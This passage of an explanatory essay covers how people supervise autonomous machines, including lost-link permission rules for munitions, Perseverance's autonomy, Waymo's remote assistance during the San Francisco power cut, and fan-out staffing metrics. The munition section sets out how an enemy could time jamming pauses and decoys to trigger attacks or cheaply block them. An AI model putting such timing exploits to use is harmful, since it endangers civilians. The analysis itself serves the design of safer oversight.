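| 0 s | The last heartbeat arrives before jamming starts | May attack | May attack |
| 3 s | Three seconds have passed without a heartbeat | Loses permission to attack, but keeps flying and watching | The same |
| 6 s | Satellite navigation has also failed for three seconds | Also loses permission to report exact coordinates | The same |
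| 14 s | Jamming pauses, and a heartbeat and a position arrive while the camera shows a decoy | May attack | Starts a five-second count |
| 16 s | Jamming resumes | May still attack | Cancels the count |
| 18 s | Three seconds have passed since the last heartbeat | Loses permission again | Still may not attack |
| 30 s | Jamming stops | May attack | Starts a new count |
| 35 s | Contact has lasted five seconds and both sensors agree | May attack | Sends an image and asks the operator |
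| 47 s | The operator approves an attack on the vehicle in the image | May attack | May attack that vehicle |
| 50 s | The tracking software jumps to a different vehicle | May attack it | Loses permission |

With fast recovery, a two-second pause in the jamming gives the munition four seconds in which it may attack, because it takes three seconds to detect that contact has failed again. An enemy who controls the jammer can choose when those seconds occur and what is in front of the camera during them. The slow rule prevents this, but under either rule the munition may still attack during the first three seconds after contact fails, when nobody could call it off.

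Oktenli wants testers to plot the permission state during simulated attacks like this one, as well as checking whether jamming or decoys fool the recognition software. The idea is still at an early stage. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes an experimental rover for studying how permissions shrink and recover, and its validation is based on simulation.

### Does this reward jamming?

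Oktenli himself raises the objection that if weapons lose permission to attack when they are jammed, an enemy can protect a position by jamming everything around it. He replies that leaving permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming, but would only leave the weapon free to act on poor evidence. He recommends designing a useful reduced mode before the mission, in which a jammed weapon could still navigate, track a target, move to a better position, relay data or return. It might even keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

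This answer works best for machines that have other useful jobs. A reconnaissance drone that loses permission to mark targets can still bring back pictures, but a munition whose only job is to attack may circle until its battery runs out, and the jamming will have prevented the attack.

Slow recovery also makes jamming easier, which Oktenli does not discuss. Under the fast rule, an enemy must block nearly every heartbeat to keep the munition from attacking, but under the slow rule, once the link has failed, blocking one heartbeat in five is enough because the five-second count never finishes. The jammer can stay silent about four-fifths of the time, and Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming is cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. Shankar and colleagues' limit of three interruptions has a similar weakness, since three outages of a little over three seconds each would send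 their drone home. Designers must weigh the risk that an enemy can easily keep a weapon from attacking against the risk that an enemy can trick it into attacking, which is clearly worse near civilians.

### Instructions that outlive their reasons

Good evidence about a target does not show that anyone still wants the mission. Britain and the United States signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, British troops attacked the American lines near New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The war was not legally over, because the treaty took effect only when both governments had ratified it, in February. But news of the signing would have given both commanders a strong reason to wait, and they could not have learned of it from anything they observed on the battlefield.

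*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) analyses a software version of this problem, in which a system receives authority to act, conditions change, and it acts anyway. The paper proposes that the system work out afresh whether it has authority at the moment of action, and halt if it can't establish that it does. This helps only if the system can obtain the relevant facts. The pipeline vehicle can measure its battery charge but has no way to find out whether the owner has cancelled the survey.

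The team gave the machine its instructions over a perfect connection before launch, but a recall needs the link that has since failed. Suppose the owner decides at 15:00 to start dropping rock on the pipe at kilometre 16. The team sends a recall and hears nothing. The vehicle may have received it and been unable to reply, or it may still be photographing gaps where the rock is about to land. A recall that is easy to send may also be easy for an enemy to forge, and better security makes the message longer and more likely to get lost.

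### Expiry times, boundaries and check-ins

An *expiry time* ends an instruction without any message, and people who know the time can assume that the machine has stopped once it passes. If the vehicle must surface by 18:00, the rock ship can wait until then, allow a margin for delay and check that the vehicle is up. The negotiators at Ghent similarly agreed that each side would return any ship it captured more than a set time after ratification. They allowed longer for more distant waters, from twelve days off most of the North American coast to 120 days in the remotest seas.

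Expiry times cut short missions that are still worthwhile. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that the reasons for a mission will change. An eight-hour instruction has about a 15% chance of becoming stale before it expires, compared with 2% for a one-hour instruction. But with a one-hour limit, any outage longer than an hour ends the mission, even though the instructions would usually still be right. PX4 can make a drone return after a maximum flight time, but this setting is off by default.

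An expiry time can also arrive at a bad moment, such as halfway through an engine burn. A sensible rule forbids the machine from starting certain actions after that time but lets it finish any that would be dangerous to interrupt. The expiry time must then be early enough to allow for finishing them.

*Geographic limits* restrict where a stale instruction can do harm, but they don't update it. They also depend on the machine knowing its position, which jamming may prevent. PX4's ordinary boundary triggers a response only after the drone has crossed it, so a newer version adds an inner boundary. For a drone with several rotors, the manual recommends a gap between the two of at least *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the drone's top speed and *a* its braking rate, plus an allowance for wind and position errors. With a top speed of 12 metres per second and a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared,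 the drone loses a strip at least 24 metres wide all the way round its working area.

With *scheduled check-ins*, the machine goes somewhere it can communicate, or turns its antenna towards home, at agreed times. Unlike the other two remedies, a check-in can bring new instructions. New Horizons had one planned for the evening after its closest approach to Pluto, when it would send fifteen minutes of data about its condition after a long silence. The pipeline vehicle has to surface to check in. If each descent uses as much charge as each ascent, which takes 3%, four check-ins use 24%, or nearly a third of the charge available for the dive. A military drone that transmits on a schedule may also reveal its position.

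A missed check-in needs its own rule because it may mean that the radio has failed, the machine is late or the machine is lost. The survey team could tell its vehicle to surface at 15:00 and, if it reaches nobody, to work only on the stretch of pipe nearest the ship for the next hour and then surface for good. The team could also tell the rock ship to stay away from that stretch until 16:30. The rock ship could then start work elsewhere once the vehicle had had time to reach that stretch, even if no message had got through.

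## How well has this worked in space, under water and underground?

The pipeline survey is an invented example, but people have supervised real machines in similar ways since at least 1999. Teams on several missions have published enough detail to show which decisions people made, which they left to the software, and what happened when something went wrong.

### A spacecraft that received goals

In May 1999, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) let a program called Remote Agent fly Deep Space 1, an experimental spacecraft. Sawyer, Muscettola and colleagues write that the program took over the jobs of generating and sequencing activities, analysing the spacecraft's condition and recovering from failures from human operators. People supplied the goals. According to the NASA report *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, they could also send immediate commands to the flight software if necessary.

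Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May, ran it for most of a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that at 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team realised Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The part of the program that issued commands had stopped, though other parts were still running.

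The first sign of trouble was a missing command. The team noticed it because they knew what the spacecraft should do next and had enough contact to see that it hadn't done it. People who know the plan can catch a failure that the software doesn't report, but only while the link works. An ion engine pushes so gently that a late shutdown is easy to correct, so the team also had time to react, which they would not have had during a landing.

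SpaceDaily reports that the cause was a timing error between two parts of the program exchanging information. The team judged it safe to finish the tests without changing the software. They had Remote Agent generate a new plan and let it fly the spacecraft for six more hours on Friday. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* describes three more simulated failures during that run. Remote Agent fixed a failed electronics unit by reactivating it, and it correctly traced another failure to a broken sensor rather than the device being monitored. The third failure involved a small thruster.

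Remote Agent met all the objectives of the experiment, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. However, a bug appeared within a day of real flight. Muscettola, quoted in the same account, said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If every run had the same chance of triggering the bug, that chance was probably no more than about one in 1,000. Timing on board probably differed from timing on the ground, in which case even many more ground runs might not have revealed the bug.

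### What Perseverance decides for itself

Remote Agent's test ended within a week, but NASA's Perseverance rover has worked on Mars since February 2021. Its team communicates with it about once a day, so they send a plan and find out later how it went. NASA (2026) announced that the rover set a record on 11 October 2026 for the distance driven on another world. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) gives the total as 45.22 kilometres.

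*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) says that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. Its breakdown, which runs to December 2025, shows that the rover chose its own way around obstacles for 75% of the distance. For another 23%, the rover followed the path its planners had sent and ignored any image processing running on board. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the 90% more carefully, as the share of the distance that the navigation software helped to "execute or evaluate". The 75% figure is a better measure of how much the rover decided, because on some of the other stretches the software may have assessed the ground without choosing the path.

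People still decide where the rover should go by setting *waypoints*, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and marking areas it must keep out of. The rover finds its own way between the points. On its longest daily drive up to the end of 2025, it covered 411.7 metres and steered itself for 403 of them. It averaged about 93 metres an hour when steering itself and 82 when following a path planned on Earth, though the planners may have used Earth-planned paths on harder ground.

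#### Changing the limits

When Perseverance landed, its software would not steer it up slopes steeper than 16 degrees. This limit hardly mattered for three years, but in spring 2024 the rover reached steeper, rockier ground and could not drive itself at all for two months. Engineers used simulations to check that steeper slopes were safe, then raised the limit.

The rover measures its progress by tracking features from one picture to the next, and it stops if the tracking fails too often. Later that year, this safeguard ended two drives early on a 75-metre stretch of ground that looked too uniform. The planners switched it off for the third drive and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could still free itself after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The tracking kept failing for the first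 26 metres, then recovered.

In both cases, people revised a limit between drives after seeing how it worked in practice, as Baum and Laux require when people supervise a machine by setting limits in advance. The people revising the limits could do this because they knew the physical reason for each one and could check whether that reason still applied.

#### An exception the rover learned to settle

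For five years, the rover's most important exception was uncertainty about its own position. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) explains that small tracking errors add up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive. If the rover calculated that it might be too close to a hazard, it stopped. People then worked out its position by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit, and sent the result to the rover. This could take a day or more. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to make the comparison itself, finding its position to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes.

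Nash and colleagues describe how the team handed over this decision in stages. The team first tested the method on pictures from 264 earlier stops, and 99% of its answers were within a metre of the position human specialists had found. Next, they ran it on Mars with old pictures, and then in *shadow mode*, in which the rover calculated its position from new pictures but did not use the result. The rover always made the calculation at least twice, and the two answers had to match exactly.

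In one shadow test, the answers from repeated runs differed by a millimetre, so the software, which required an exact match, rejected them. The difference was too small to endanger the rover, but investigating it led the engineers to faulty memory in the processor, which was not built to withstand radiation. They isolated the bad memory and relaxed the rule to allow a difference of about ten centimetres. In the first live use, one run failed a memory check and the next two agreed, so the rover accepted the answer. The exact-match rule was too strict for routine work, but during testing it exposed a fault before anything depended on the result.

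#### Scheduling the day

Perseverance also decides when to do much of its work. Until October 2023, it carried out activities at times set by people on Earth, who allowed extra minutes for each activity in case it ran long. If an activity finished early, the rover stayed awake with nothing to do. Chien, Francis and Gaines report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that onboard planning software now adjusts the schedule to conditions and to how long activities actually take. The rover can start the next activity sooner or sleep to save energy.

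By December 2025, the planner had handled more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days, according to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026). It revised the schedule about 16 times a day, but scientists and engineers had requested the activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%.

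The planner behind that gain took seven years to reach Mars. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, date the start of development to 2016. The team began its main tests only after the rover had operated conventionally for about 500 Martian days, which gave them real plans and measurements to test with. They also designed the planner not to reconsider activities it has already scheduled. It can therefore miss a better schedule, but it finishes quickly on the rover's slow computer.

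#### Routes planned by AI and checked by people

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that an AI model had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude analysed orbital images and slope data and set the waypoints. Claude did this work on Earth, where it took over part of the human planners' job, and the rover itself gained no autonomy.

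Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulated rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. For example, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely.

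People approved each plan before the rover received it. They had time because the rover could stay parked while they worked. Two successful drives do not show how often such routes would fail without review. Anthropic says the engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time, but the saving will depend on how much checking they continue to do.

### Surfacing as a way out

An underwater vehicle may have less contact with its team than Perseverance does, even when it is only a few kilometres away from them. The research vehicles with the 30-byte link could receive only an order to abort, and a vehicle with no acoustic link has to rely entirely on its instructions until it surfaces.

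Aborting is a useful command in open water because the vehicle floats to the surface, where it is safer and can find its position by satellite and call its team by radio. A rover that stops is usually safe too, but stopping does not improve its communications.

Under ice, an offshore platform or a ship, the same response could lose the vehicle. It would float up until it was pinned against the obstacle, where it could not reach satellites or a radio. To get back to open water, it would need a working motor, enough battery and a good estimate of its position.

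Completing many dives in open water provides little evidence that the same lost-link behaviour will work under ice. Suppose a vehicle uses 5% of its battery per kilometre and must keep 20% in reserve. In open water, it can travel 16 kilometres before surfacing, and it could still float up if its motor failed. Under ice, it must turn back after eight kilometres, and a motor failure at the far end would leave it trapped.

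### Five interventions in sixty minutes

Underground robots can't float up to regain contact, and rock blocks their radio signals. DARPA, an American military research agency, tested ways of working under these conditions in its Subterranean Challenge. In the September 2021 final, robots searched a course of tunnels, caves and imitation city spaces for 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. Teams scored a point for each object they identified and located to within five metres. Only one person per team could supervise the robots.

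*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the third-placed team, MARBLE, from the University of Colorado. Its two walking robots and two wheeled robots chose their own routes, kept exploring when they lost contact, and later returned to radio range to report. The wheeled robots could also drop radio beacons to extend the network. The supervisor launched the robots, checked their reports before submitting them, and took over with a joystick five times after the launches.

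| Start | Purpose | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | Guide a walking robot through a narrow cave corridor | 4 minutes | Led to two finds |
| 21:54 | Guide the other walking robot through fog in a tunnel | 10 minutes | Led to six finds |
| 35:04 | Keep a wheeled robot from leaving the course | 24 seconds | Robot stayed on the course |
| 39:24 | Take the first walking robot down some stairs | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Failed because the link was intermittent |
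| 49:40 | Keep the other wheeled robot from leaving the course | 21 seconds | Robot stayed on the course |

One table in the paper swaps the numbers of finds for the cave and the tunnel, but three passages in the text attribute six finds to the fog intervention. The two interventions at the exit were precautions, because the software already treated the area outside as explored.

Two interventions led to eight of the team's 18 finds. The winning team had 23. In the fog, the robot could not plan a route, so the supervisor steered it using pictures from its camera and then let it explore by itself again. This used the supervisor's time efficiently, because ten minutes of help opened up a new area that the robot could search alone. But the team had not planned to send live pictures from the walking robots, and added them during the final event only after noticing that the radio network had spare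 capacity. With the worse link they had expected, the supervisor might not have been able to see where the robot was going.

At the stairs, the robot needed help because its sensor did not reach far enough down to recognise the steps from above, and this type of robot can only go down stairs safely by walking backwards. The supervisor tried to steer it, but messages were getting through only intermittently. Twenty-two seconds after the supervisor started trying, the other walking robot slipped on a rock elsewhere and fell. It had no program for getting up, and the supervisor had no way to lift it.

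Trouble and poor reception often have the same cause. A robot that goes round a corner or down to another level meets unfamiliar ground and also puts more rock between itself and the nearest radio. If the link works in 90% of a course but half of the trouble occurs in the other 10%, only half of the calls for help will get through, compared with 90% if robots got stuck at random places. Average link availability can therefore greatly overstate the chance of a rescue.

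MARBLE's robots could cope with a failed rescue because they did not need a person's help to stay safe. The robot at the stairs had already explored a raised subway platform without stepping over the edge. When the team lost contact with it during the rescue attempt, they lost time and perhaps some points, but not the robot. Rescue by a person was a good way to get more out of the mission, but it would have been a poor substitute for a robot that could keep itself safe.

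The supervisor also spotted objects in the camera pictures that the recognition software had missed, but again only where pictures got through. These accounted for five of the 18 finds. The robots passed another six objects that their software did not report. The supervisor received information about three of these but was too busy to notice them, and the other three were in places with no contact.

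### What these missions have in common

Most of these accounts come from the people who built or ran the machines, and teams have more reason to publish a success than a failure. MARBLE's results come from a single one-hour run. But the accounts describe many faults and help show why the missions survived them.

Perseverance usually drives about 93 metres an hour, a distance that a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers in seven seconds. Nobody can walk in front of it, and an error endangers only the rover and its mission. The rover can also wait. Maimone and colleagues report that when wildfires closed JPL to all but emergency staff in January 2025, the team suspended operations for twelve days and then resumed them.

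Because waiting is safe, the team can accept faults that would be unacceptable elsewhere. Engineers sometimes let scientists choose a rock that was likely to make the drill slip, because a slip would stop the drill and could set work back several days but would rarely cause damage. However, a rover on Mars can still get stuck permanently, as an earlier one, Spirit, did when it drove into a sand trap in 2009.

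The rover also depends on a large expert team, and up to 60 engineers have run its driving, arm and sampling systems. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 of them left, and the mission replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Testing of some new driving features fell behind, so the team kept those features switched off. With autonomy, people don't have to steer every metre, but they still have to set the limits, investigate faults and test each change.

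The table compares these conditions with two other uses. The entries for the farm robot and the delivery drone are typical cases.

| Condition | Perseverance | Underground robots | Farm robot in an orchard | Delivery drone over a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow surroundings | Yes | Mostly, apart from moving doors and other robots | Mostly | No |
| Few bystanders | None | Few, if any | Few, and the farmer can keep them away | Many |
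| Long preparation | Seven years for the scheduler alone | Three years, with rehearsals in mines | Possible for the maker | Possible for the operator |
| Usable safe state | Stop and wait | Stop, possibly out of contact | Stop and wait | Hover briefly, then find somewhere to land |
| Expert team | Up to 60 engineers | One practised supervisor and the robots' developers | Usually one farmer | A few operators |

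The arrangement should carry over fairly well to the orchard, provided the robot's maker does the work of the expert team. The farmer can't be expected to decide when it is safe to switch off a fault check, so the robot should stop and refer the fault to the maker.

Delivering by drone over a city is much harder. A company can pay for long tests and hire experts, but it can't remove the people below or let a drone hover for twelve days. It would have to create a safe state, for example by choosing routes that always keep an empty landing place within reach, and give up deliveries where no such route exists.

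Preparation is also less useful on a battlefield, because an enemy can learn what a machine handles well and present it with something else. The 264 earlier stops were good evidence of how Perseverance would perform later because the next stretch of Mars was likely to resemble the last.

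## How many machines can one person supervise?

Up to 60 engineers have run a single rover on Mars, but a company with a fleet of driverless taxis needs each person to look after many machines. The number of machines one person can supervise at once is called the *fan-out*. It depends on how often the machines need help, how long each request takes to answer, and whether the requests arrive together.

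### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate fan-out from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. Then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

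A machine with nine minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction time needs a person's attention for one minute in every ten, so in theory one person could supervise ten such machines.

Making a machine more independent does not always raise its fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts orders as logical statements. It might work alone for much longer, but the orders would also take longer to write. If neglect time rose from nine minutes to thirty and interaction time from one minute to five, fan-out would fall from ten to seven. A long statement of intent likewise saves attention only if the machine then works alone for long enough to make up for the time spent writing it.

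Olsen and Goodrich also compare a slow link to neglect, because in both cases the machine has to operate without human input. Methods for slow links, such as sending waypoints instead of steering commands, therefore also let one person supervise more machines.

### How waiting lowers the number

The formula assumes that each machine gets attention the moment it needs it. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it also ignores false alarms. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct it for waiting. A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the person works out what to do, but interaction time already includes that. The corrected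 formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The table applies it to the same machine, with invented wait times. The last row adds the communication delay in the same way, assuming the person watches for the result before moving on.

| Waits included | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 ÷ 1 + 1 | 10 |
| Half a minute in a queue | 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 | 7 |
| Also a minute and a half before the person notices | 9 ÷ 3 + 1 | 4 |
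| Also a one-minute round-trip delay | 9 ÷ 4 + 1 | 3.25 |

With a round-trip delay of twenty minutes and no other waits, a person who watched for each result could supervise only 1.4 machines. Turning to another machine during the delay makes more sense, but the person must then recall the first machine's situation when its answer arrives. Cummings and Mitchell expected this switching to take time but could not measure it separately. They regard the corrected figure as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

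### Experiments with several drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on twelve people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, command the drones to arm and fire. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with thirteen.

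Each volunteer had one of four kinds of software support. One group saw the schedule as a table of text, and another saw it as a coloured timeline. A third group's timeline also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes. The fourth group used management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within thirty seconds.

Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed, which accounted for an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution. In the busier session, adding the waits to the formula lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for management by exception, in which operators had to act only to stop the computer, but even they could supervise about a third fewer drones than the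 simple formula predicted.

The recommendations backfired in the busier session. Operators who received them became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed help, and long queues built up towards the end.

These percentages are rough because each group had only three people. None of the volunteers had flown drones in real operations, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, which may have made the work harder. But the underground search described earlier supports the same conclusion. MARBLE's supervisor had four robots and was too busy to notice information about three objects that the team could have scored.

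Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. The range is wide partly because the jobs differed. Steering an aircraft by hand leaves little attention for a second one, but a person who only changes the aircraft's goals can handle several.

A *swarm*, a large group of machines that coordinate with one another, counts as one machine in the formula if one command directs the whole group, because the person interacts with it once whether it has ten members or a hundred. But if each member can refer exceptions to the person, a hundred members can still send a hundred requests. Adding members also stops helping at some point. Olsen and Goodrich note that sending several robots after the same target is pointless, and that robots starting in a crowded space get in each other's way.

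### Requests as a queue

Fan-out assumes that a person attends to machines in a steady rotation, but real requests arrive irregularly and pile up. Suppose 100 machines each need help every 100 minutes on average, and each request takes 45 seconds to answer. One request arrives every minute on average, so one person answering them all is busy 75% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

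If the requests arrive at random, each waits on average a little over a minute before the person turns to it. Adding twenty machines would keep the person busy 90% of the time and triple the average wait, to nearly three and a half minutes. If ten people shared the requests from 1,000 machines, each would be busy 75% of the time, but the average wait would drop to a few seconds because somebody would usually be free.

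All this assumes that the machines need help independently of one another. If one event makes all 100 request help at once, the last one waits 75 minutes for an answer. Ten people sharing 1,000 machines would take just as long, because sharing the work evens out only random peaks in demand. Machines that have been answered also start sending new requests, so one person would need about two hours and twenty minutes to clear the queue.

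### Staffing of driverless taxis

Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of them worked in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A message typically took 0.15 seconds to reach an American centre and 0.25 seconds to reach one abroad, so most of the delay normally came from people rather than the link.

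Forty-three cars per assistant is far above the twelve aircraft in the simulations, but the jobs are hardly comparable. Waymo's assistants answer specific questions from any car that sends them, rather than following particular cars, and the car can reject their advice.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that seven American developers of driverless vehicles refused to disclose the rate to the senator. The staffing figures put only a loose upper limit on it. Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If every ride had led to one 45-second request, the assistants would have been busy a little over 40% of the time. Waymo's small staff could therefore have handled fairly frequent requests on an average day.

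The ratio may also have changed since February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas and did not disclose its exact fleet sizes.

### Why exceptions cluster

If 100 machines each requested help independently, once every 100 minutes on average, ten or more would do so within the same minute only about once in twenty years. In practice, large groups of requests are much more common because the machines share causes of trouble. Fog can obscure every camera's view in a district, and a power cut can put out all its traffic lights. One jammer can affect every drone in a valley, and a faulty update can affect every machine that installs it. Identical software also makes requests more likely to coincide. Human drivers at a junction where the lights are out hesitate for different reasons and lengths of time, but cars with the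 same confidence threshold tend to request help in the same conditions.

The event that causes the requests often disrupts the link too. Jamming does so by definition, and a power cut can disable mobile phone masts. Even an intact link may be too slow to carry all the requests promptly. Suppose ten vehicles survey the pipeline and share an acoustic channel that carries one 30-byte message every four seconds. If a current stirs up silt around all of them, their ten reports take forty seconds to send. Ten small pictures, at seven messages each, take nearly five minutes to send.

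### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers.

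Accounts from both sides became available when the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees passenger services that use driverless cars, asked what had happened. In its response, Waymo (2026) said that cars wait at the junction until an assistant answers. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this timeline:

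| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
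| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time |

Suspending the service did not end the trouble at once, probably because many cars still had to cross dark junctions to get back to a depot.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers its records incomplete.

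Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The surge therefore held up calls in which dispatchers could have told Waymo which cars to move first. The outage may have weakened the link as well. A Waymo spokesperson partly blamed its "impact on local connectivity" for the late confirmations, according to a press report republished by LightSource.

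A shortage of assistants does not fully explain the delays. If Waymo had 70 assistants on duty, as it did two months later, and each of the 829 cars had sent one 45-second request, the assistants could have answered every request in about nine minutes. But they also served other cities, and a car that had crossed one dark junction could ask again at the next. Some cars could not have moved even with an answer. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on law and technology, noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that assistants who treat each car separately may struggle to untangle them.

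Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation partly supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. Even if a check makes each car safer, it can reduce the safety of the fleet when hundreds of cars need it at once.

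Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces requests about dark signals. An internal alert also now warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner than they did in December.

These changes deal with dark traffic lights, but the next cluster had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor saying that cars struggled with growing crowds and traffic, then blocked key streets. A fleet operator can prepare for each kind of event it has already seen, but it also needs a way to handle a surge with a new cause.

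### What regulators did next

Waymo at first treated the number of stalled cars as confidential and declined to give it at a hearing in January 2026, but disclosed it three weeks later.

In April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, if emergency officials close an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The department can also restrict the size of a fleet. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) dates the first draft to August 2024, so the department did not write the rules in response to the power cut.

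Companies must also report *immobilizations* and say whether several of their cars were involved. But the Assembly's paper defines an immobilization as a stop after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely, so fewer than 4% of the 1,593 stops would count. If a car blocked a junction for half an hour while waiting for an assistant and then drove on, the company would not have to report it as an immobilization. The commission's measure would be better for detecting an overloaded queue because it covers any stop of two minutes or more that needs outside help.

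Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety agency to oversee remote assistance, for which it had set no standards. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiment described above, had already told Insurance Journal that the outage showed the need for regulation (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### Remedies and their costs

Suppose the 100 machines in the earlier example are cars, and they all stop and ask at once. The operator has several ways to avoid a 75-minute queue.

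*Triage* means answering the most urgent requests first. If five of the cars are blocking ambulances, one person can free them in under four minutes, but finding those five takes more than eight minutes if the person has to look at every request for five seconds. Software can sort the requests faster, but a car may be unable to detect that an ambulance two streets away needs its lane. Dispatchers know this, so a hotline with its own staff makes triage much more useful. Triage also makes the less urgent cars wait longer, and if they are stuck in a line, the operator may have to release them in a particular order.

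A *group answer* applies one decision to every machine with the same problem, as Waymo's blackout marking partly does. It could reduce the 75 minutes to 45 seconds, but one mistake would then affect every machine in the group. If a person gets one answer in 100 wrong, answering 100 cars separately produces one mistake on average, while a single group answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong for all 100 cars. In an individual case cited by Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

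The cases must also be similar enough for one answer to fit them all. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car allowed to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop still needs to recognise a police officer and follow different rules there.

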